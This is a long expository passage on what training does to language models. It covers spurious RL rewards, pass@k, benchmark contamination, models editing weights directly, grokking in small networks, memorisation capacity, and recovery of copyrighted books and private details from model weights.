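One such ability they identified is reasoning by writing Python code, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B often does even though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards, whatever the reward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. But writing code more often can explain only part of the 21 points that random rewards added. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% code to 90% would have raised the overall score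 by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%, and even always writing code would have raised it only to 60.9%.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model could not have learned any mathematics in between.

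Coin-toss rewards favour no answer on average, yet they still push the model in a consistent direction. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this effect to a safety limit in GRPO, which discourages a single update from moving a token's probability outside a band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.50 can leave its band in either direction, below 0.40 or above 0.60, so the limit acts on both sides. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below 0.68, but it can't rise above 1.02, because no probability exceeds 1. For this token, the limit therefore resists only decreases, and over many steps likely tokens tend to become even more likely. If the model's most likely answer is usually right, its score improves.

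*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that random rewards with such a limit mainly change how varied a model's output is. It warns against using this effect in place of real rewards.

### Right once in 64 tries

To separate elicitation from new skill, researchers often measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

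pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries (1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96). Training that raises its first-try success rate from 5% to 60% may therefore add no new ability, because the model could already find the answer. A user who asks only once will still get a correct answer far more often.

The first-try score can even rise while pass@k falls. For example, the original model might solve each of 100 test problems 5% of the time. Training then raises this to 60% on 90 problems and lowers it to zero on the other ten. The first-try score rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 90%. The original model overtakes the trained one at about 45 attempts per problem.

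*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual problems, in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models did better on the first try, but the base models, meaning the same models before RL, overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

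With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, it had produced at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. The researchers also found that base models assigned a high probability to the solutions that trained models wrote, though they checked this on only two problems.

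They found a clear exception in distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. A developer who wants to add abilities overnight may therefore do better to train the model on a stronger model's solutions than to use RL on its own attempts.

### When reinforcement learning adds a skill

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. More steps alone may not help, because RL has trouble with problems that the model almost never solves. If the chance of success is one in 10,000 and the model makes eight attempts, all eight fail more than 99.9% of the time. Every attempt then earns a reward of 0, so the training program has no successful answer to make more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning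 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason that ordinary RL stays within the base model's range. The paper argues that a curriculum, which normally means moving from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond that range. It counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

A model can also gain a skill by becoming more reliable at each step of a long task. Suppose it does each step correctly half the time and a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will complete the whole task on its first try 36% of the time. In a case like this, eliciting small skills the model already had produces a large skill it lacked, so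 the distinction between eliciting a skill and creating one depends partly on what we count as a skill.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, provide some evidence for this. They generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, and tested it on 300 others. The base model did well on short calculations and worse on long ones. After training with correct rewards on expressions of five or ten steps, its reward exceeded the base model's best in 16 attempts. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved but didn't pass that mark.

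This only partly answers Yue and colleagues. Sixteen attempts are few, since their base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers, because many of the results were long decimals. An answer of 6,500 gets about half the reward when the right answer is 6,490.42. A model could therefore raise its reward by approximating better, without solving more problems exactly.

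There is less evidence from larger systems. Cursor's figures for the simulated training of Composer 2 suggest that it did more than bring out abilities the model already had, but they are the company's own figures. The results for smaller models suggest that RL on problems a model sometimes solves mainly makes it more reliable. To learn new skills, a model seems to need tasks arranged so that it can succeed at easier ones on the way to harder ones.

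### The test may have been in the training data

The Qwen models may also have improved because their earlier training data contained the test problems. This is called benchmark contamination, and Wu and colleagues found strong signs of it. They gave the models only the first part of each problem and asked them to continue. One prompt contained the first 40% of a problem and stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60%.

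| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the figure was 2.0%. A model normally can't solve a problem without reading all of it, so Qwen had probably memorised many of the MATH-500 problems together with their solutions.

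Problems written after the model's training data were collected can test this explanation. Training that only helps a model recall stored answers should raise its score on older problems but not on these. The random arithmetic expressions are such problems because a generator produced them after Alibaba released the model. On these expressions, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

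Shao and colleagues had seen a similar difference between two years of AIME, an American school competition. On the 2024 problems, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

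Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work on Qwen. Their evidence is strong for MATH-500, but the arithmetic test is also a different kind of task. Many of the habits that help with a word problem are of little use in a long decimal calculation, so random rewards might fail on it even if the model had never seen either test before.

The Minerva results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had stored the Minerva problems, yet Wang and colleagues raised its score on them from 11.0% to 35.3% by training it on 16 problems. Better formatting and elicitation can explain such a gain without stored answers. Contamination may also have affected the pass@k results on older tests, because each of a model's hundreds of attempts is another chance to recall a stored solution.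 But the base model's lead on Minerva is hard to explain by contamination.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model and describes particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. To test this mechanism, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of what the tests are meant to establish, because a model can also start getting a question right by learning to finish its answer properly.

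### Changing the weights by hand

In November 2026, two groups reported improving a model's mathematics without any training. In both experiments, a language model inspected a set of weights and wrote code to change some of them directly.

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT described the first experiment in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million of them. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the small model often got stuck repeating itself. In a first sample of 96 answers, 85 ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the loops to a pattern in two of the model's layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to weaken it. Astra could test its ideas by running the small model on practice problems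 for up to 50 rounds.

The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%. The share of mathematics answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which explains most of the improvement, since a model that rarely finishes an answer can't score much above zero. Astra then tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, and raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The large gains came from removing an obstacle to using an ability the model already had.

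In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. They gave it its graded answers to practice problems and a programming environment that blocked gradients. It could run itself up to 20 times in each session. The problem at the start was again that the model failed to stop. 80.5% of its answers hit the 4,096-token limit before they were complete, but 96% of those it finished were right.

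One of its edits shows how the method works. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Qwen3.5-27B compared the average position for answers that finished with the average for answers that ran out of tokens. The difference gives a direction u in that space. It then reduced what one layer writes along that direction by 5%:

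new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

Here W is a grid of weights and u has length 1. If the layer would have output the values (3, 4) and u points along the first axis, it now outputs (2.85, 4). This edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The gain narrowly passed the researchers' test of statistical significance (p = 0.038).

Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew from the other five without changing anything. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, or about 260 more right answers out of 3,920. It only added 0.5 to one type of setting, the time-step bias, throughout the model's linear-attention layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. Another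 edit gained 4.0 points. The third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

Each of these sessions started again from the original weights, so the gains do not build on one another, although the paper presents the sessions as a model that only gets better. The three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order, but three unrelated results would do so one time in six.

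Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4-billion-weight version made random changes that broke it, and eventually withdrew them. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-weight model could also repair deliberate damage. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of it with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy on 200 problems from 58.5% to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged grid by looking for unusually large weights and capped them, but it also altered 19 other grids. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0% with all these changes, and to 55.0% when the researchers kept only the change to the damaged grid.

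Each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor, so this kind of edit could fit into an overnight update. But Fan and colleagues tested only one family of models, and mathematics was the only skill they tried to improve in undamaged models. The Rio Times' automated newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the MIT work, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably make such edits only because its training data included earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

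## A small network that memorises sums before it learns the rule

In 2022, researchers reported that a small network could memorise its training examples and then, much later in the same run, learn the rule behind them, which they called grokking. These networks are small enough for researchers to study how they move from memorising to using a rule. This pattern also suggests that the effect of further training can be hard to predict, because the test score can stay flat for most of a run and then jump.

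### A thousand steps to memorise, a million to generalise

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a limit, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. Their best-known run used division with a limit of 97. They trained a network with about 400,000 weights on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

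Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed for the first 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after about a million. A test at step 50,000 would have correctly shown that the network had so far only memorised its examples.

The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough. Another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, had 14,400 possible questions. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of them, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore multiplied the time by between five and eight. With much more data, the training and held-out scores rose almost together. The networks did not learn some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the answers.

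Adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the gradient, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes the researchers tried. At their usual settings it removes 0.1% per step, so a weight with zero gradient halves in about 690 steps. But grokking doesn't always require weight decay. The million-step run used none, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

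The right amount of weight decay varies from one network to another. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a network of about 12,000 weights trained on addition with a limit of 10. Without weight decay, 2 runs in 10 grokked. At 0.1, 9 in 10 did, and at 1.0, the value Power and colleagues normally used, none did.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network gets its answers. The network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to 0 on reaching 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these roughly 3,830 sums, and after around 10,000 training steps its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%.

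The network turns numbers into points on circles and adds their angles. We can follow the method with the sum 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°.

1. Place the numbers. 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which here are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1).
2. Add the angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total:
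   - cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
   - sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
3. Read off the answer. The network gives every possible answer c a score, cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c). The answer 1, at 30°, scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins, so the answer is 1.

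The wrapping needs no extra step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles at once. Counting up to 113 goes round these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, so neighbouring numbers are far apart on most of them. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

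Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% instead. This is stronger evidence of a rule than a held-out score because it shows how the network reaches its answers, and there is no reason for a lookup table to depend on five particular frequencies.

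### Gradual change behind a flat score

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier checkpoints using two measures. The restricted loss is the network's error with only those five frequencies kept, and it falls as the circles become able to solve the task by themselves. The excluded loss is the network's error on the training sums with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to rely on the circles.

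| Training steps | Inside the network | Loss on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss falls: the network memorises | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall: the circles form | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrink sharply: the memorised answers fade | Drops suddenly |

The test score therefore jumped after the network had largely built its method for adding. Until the jump, the memorising weights probably interfered with its answers to new sums. Weight decay gradually removed them, because the circles could do the same job with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a similar account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a more efficient general one.

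Nobody could have used these two measures to forecast the jump, because the researchers had to understand the finished network before defining them. Nanda and colleagues add that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. They also needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network on one task.

### How much the weights can store

A lookup table grows with the number of examples, while a rule stays the same size. So we might expect a model to start learning rules when it runs out of room to memorise examples. Morris and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a model can store.

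They measure memorisation by compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a program can use the model to compress the text to about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such texts arise. The unintended memorisation of a text is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

unintended memorisation = log₂ (trained model's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

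If the trained model gives the lower probability, the result counts as zero. The earlier list of sums contained the misprint 47 + 38 = 86. A reference model that can add might give 86 a probability of 0.001, while a model trained on the list gives it 0.9. The trained model has then memorised log₂(0.9/0.001), or about 9.8 bits. Both models might give the correct answer, 85, a probability of 0.99, so the memorisation is zero even if the correct sum was in the training data.

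No perfect reference exists for ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more text as the reference. The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on this choice, because any general pattern the reference model has not learned will count as memorisation.

To measure capacity, researchers trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so everything a model retains about them is memorised. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

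When models were trained on real text, their performance on held-out text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to memorise each example has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation. They also call this grokking, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Power and colleagues observed the change within one network trained on a fixed dataset.

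At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation, because the biggest models in the study had 1.5 billion weights and those used to measure capacity had at most 20 million.

The table compares this capacity with three amounts of text. Morris and colleagues estimate a modern training corpus of 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token. The other two rows use the same rate and assume 1,000 tokens per conversation. The second row assumes a chatbot that has 100 million conversations in a night.

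| Text | Size | Compared with 3.6 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 7,000 GB | About 1,900 times as large |
| All of one night's conversations | 47 GB | 13 times as large |
| 14,000 selected conversations | 0.0065 GB | 0.2% |

The model can store only a tiny part of its training corpus word for word, though it may retain some texts almost whole, as the next section describes. It couldn't store the whole night's conversations either. But a developer may train on only a small selection of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues used roughly 14,000 to train a model of this size. The model could in principle memorise all of those, although it would have to fit them alongside everything it had already learned.

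### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that some small networks learned the rule straight away even though they had enough capacity to memorise every training answer, so limited capacity can't fully explain grokking. They argue that speed matters too, and that a network groks when it can memorise the answers faster than it can learn the rule.

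To test this, they timed the two processes separately. They trained networks on division with various limits and recorded how long each took to reach 99% on held-out questions. They also trained the same networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. The time this took depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f)

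With a limit of 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which would fill 40% of the capacity of a network with 138,000 weights. By this formula, that network would need about 1,030 passes to memorise the answers, while one with 552,000 weights would need 37. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but the time this took fell less steeply with size than the time to memorise. Networks beyond a certain size therefore memorised the answers first and learned the rule after a delay.

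Across ten limits, the size at which the two times crossed correlated closely (0.988) with the size at which networks began to grok consistently, though it was typically about 48% too high. The researchers calculated both sizes partly from the same held-out scores, so the two are not fully independent. The formulas also predicted that above a limit of about 168, where there are more questions to memorise, no network would grok in every run. A few did at limits of 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

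These networks stored only 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the training. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which erodes stored information, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. They counted only what the network stored about the final answer, whereas Morris and colleagues counted all 64 tokens. They also trained for fewer than 100,000 steps, compared with a million. An appendix mentions an earlier estimate of 2.16. Bits per weight therefore depends on both the model and how it is trained. At 0.785 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights would hold about 0.8 gigabytes instead of 3.6.

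### Grokking in language models

The network in the million-step run went through its data roughly 100,000 times, while a large language model usually sees most of its first training text about once. Attempts to produce grokking outside arithmetic have had mixed results. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat unusual set-up. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) used simplified language models with up to 350,000 examples, and reports that enlarging the model and the dataset together was very difficult.

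Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. They matched groups of these texts with similar test questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Performance on the questions often rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, and the texts that took longest to memorise tended to have the longest delays before performance rose.

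The whole model did not grok at a single moment. This could explain why a large model seems to improve smoothly. If it learned 1,000 small skills, each in a sudden jump but at random times over 100 days, its average score would rise by about one percentage point a day.

Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, which makes the jumps look sharper because each group's score was bound to rise around that time. A low loss on a text also doesn't prove memorisation in the strict sense, because a model can predict a text well from general knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be low even on text the model hasn't yet seen.

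OLMoE is divided into sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Li and colleagues found that similar texts came to use more similar sets of experts even after the loss had levelled off. This similarity correlated strongly with test scores. Developers can calculate it during training, unlike the measures used for the addition network.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied grammar using pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase containing the contrast, and used the model's exposure to such phrases instead of the usual split between training and test data. They found delayed generalisation in five areas of grammar. The model's internal representations also became more predictive of which sentences were grammatical.

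### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

A related debate concerns larger models that suddenly gain abilities smaller ones lack. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abrupt jumps on many benchmarks as models grew, although, as Nanda and colleagues note, the models' loss fell smoothly. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right independently with the same probability, the scores are:

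| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in the first column produces a long flat stretch and then a steep rise in the second. The steep rise still matters to users, who usually need the whole answer. But a developer who measures performance on each token can anticipate the rise.

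Grokking is harder to explain this way, because the held-out loss also dropped suddenly, even though it gives partial credit. Only the measures that separated the circles from the memorised answers changed gradually. So some sudden gains are more than an effect of scoring, even when the model has been changing gradually inside.

Newer work on language models points to a similar mixture. Li and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores, so all-or-nothing scoring may have made some of their jumps look more sudden than they were. Muckatira and colleagues also measured compression, which gives partial credit, and found that most of the improvement on their substitute for held-out data fell within the period of delayed generalisation. This suggests that the model itself changed, though over a period rather than all at once.

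### Forecasting one more night of training

A late jump of the kind Power and colleagues saw is unlikely in a typical overnight fine-tuning run, which goes through its examples a few times rather than thousands. A visible improvement is more likely to come from small gains that add up. Suppose a night's training raises the accuracy of each token by two percentage points. A rise from 90% to 92% increases the share of correct ten-token answers from 35% to 43%, which users may well notice, while a rise from 50% to 52% leaves that share at about 0.1%. A developer can forecast such gains better from the held-out loss than from the number of fully correct answers.

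Further training can also make a network lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues predicted and then observed this "ungrokking", in which the network goes back to memorising after further training on too small a dataset. This is one more reason to test old skills on held-out examples when fine-tuning on a few thousand new ones.

Even a flat held-out loss doesn't show whether a network is about to improve. At both step 2,000 and step 9,000, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had memorised its training sums and did badly on new ones. Another 5,000 steps of training barely changed its test score after step 2,000, but raised it to nearly 100% after step 9,000.

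## Books that can be recovered from a model's weights

The small networks in the grokking experiments memorised a few thousand sums, but some large language models have memorised whole novels. In 2025 a group of computer scientists and lawyers measured how much of 200 books various models had stored. They used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because these let researchers compute the exact probability of every token. The results matter for copyright, since several courts have had to decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The results also matter for updates, because users' private details can end up in the weights in the same way as a novel.

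### Measuring a book fifty tokens at a time

The method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses passages of 100 tokens. The researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and compute the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each computed with all the earlier text in view:

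p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the chance that the model reproduces the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is roughly once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token the chance is 61%, and at 50% it is about one in a quadrillion. The researchers don't have to make these attempts, because running the model once over the passage gives all 50 probabilities.

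Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, an average of about 87% per token. To check whether so low a probability is evidence of memorisation, they tried the method on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one novel, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole in-copyright books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

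The researchers measure a whole book by starting a new passage every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage is the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that falls inside at least one extracted continuation.

### Harry Potter and 199 other books

All 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. The table shows coverage of four books in ten of the 14 models.

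| Model | First *Harry Potter* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | *The Hunger Games* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3% | 81.2% | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 80.0% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.2% | 30.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36.4% | 71.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 34.8% | 67.3% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V1 67B | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
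| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 16.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Phi 4 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Pythia's training data also included Books3, yet the model memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*, so a model doesn't necessarily memorise a book it was trained on. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B remain high under a much stricter test, which counts only text the model would reproduce in at least half of its attempts. 43% of *Harry Potter* passes this test.

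The researchers supply the true text before every passage, so high coverage doesn't prove that anyone could extract the whole book. They also had Llama 3.1 70B continue from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, using only its own output from then on. It produced nearly all of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers have also recovered long passages of books from commercial chatbots.

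Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B, including some bestsellers such as *The Goldfinch* (1.1%) and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* (1.2%). Across random passages from Books3, the model had memorised an average of only about 0.6%, though it had stored a few books almost whole.

### Patterns or a compressed library

In copyright cases, AI companies tend to argue that a model contains only statistical patterns, while authors describe it as full of copies.

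The weights contain no separate file for each book, as the companies say, but a pattern can be so specific that it fits only one text. If the weights make each successive word of a chapter almost certain, they hold that chapter in a usable form. General knowledge of English and fantasy novels can't explain such high probabilities, since the same models gave negligible probabilities to passages from novels outside their training data. The claim that a model learns only patterns is false for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*.

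Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a small number of books, but very little of most books. In this it differs from a compressed library, which would return every book in it. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, the model has room for less than 0.5% of a modern training corpus.

However, low coverage doesn't show that a book is absent, because the test misses some memorised text. With prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50, the coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%, though longer prompts made little difference for some other books. The test also misses near-copies because it requires an exact match. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 99% but the fiftieth has only 0.1%, because the model gives a different spelling a much higher probability, the passage scores 0.06% and fails.

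### Why some text sticks

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to tell why a finished model has memorised one book but not another. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions into ordinary web text, and decided at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the insertions made up less than 0.1% of the data.

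Models were much more likely to memorise text that was repeated, but the effect of repetition depended on the size of the whole dataset. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer repetitions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) puts the number needed for substantial word-for-word recall at about 64 for a model with 1 billion weights, 32 for one with 3 billion and 16 for one with 8 billion. It suggests that two or three might be enough for a model with 70 billion weights, but this extrapolates a long way from three measurements.

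Wei and colleagues also varied when the inserted text appeared in training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, earlier checkpoints had learned some of it, but the finished model had forgotten it. When the same text appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. These models had 1 billion weights, and larger ones may forget less.

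How much memorisation researchers find also depends on how they measure it, because a model that can't recite a text may still have stored something about it. One model with 8 billion weights had a measurably lower loss on a Wikipedia passage when the training data contained four copies of it, but word-for-word recall only began to show at 16 copies.

Llama 3 stored far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 did, even though Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many. Dilution alone can't explain this difference. The newer dataset may have contained more copies or quotations of the book, or Meta may have used books more often or later in training. Cooper and colleagues could not tell which, because Meta has not published the data.

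### Private details in users' conversations

A developer who trains a chatbot on recent conversations adds them at the end of training, when the model is most likely to memorise text, and may go through them several times. The conversations are also a small dataset compared with the original corpus, but the effect of dataset size is less clear in fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small, specialised dataset may even reduce memorisation, though it does not remove the risk. The study also covers personal details that appear only in the model's inputs, so a developer can't assume that details in users' messages are safe just because the model is trained to predict only the chatbot's replies.

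*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 customer-service dialogues, then hid details such as a customer's preferred price range or food and asked the model to choose the right one from a list. The model often chose the customer's real preference. Training on artificial dialogues that followed the same business procedures made this less common. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling a detail unaided, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would reveal such details in normal use.

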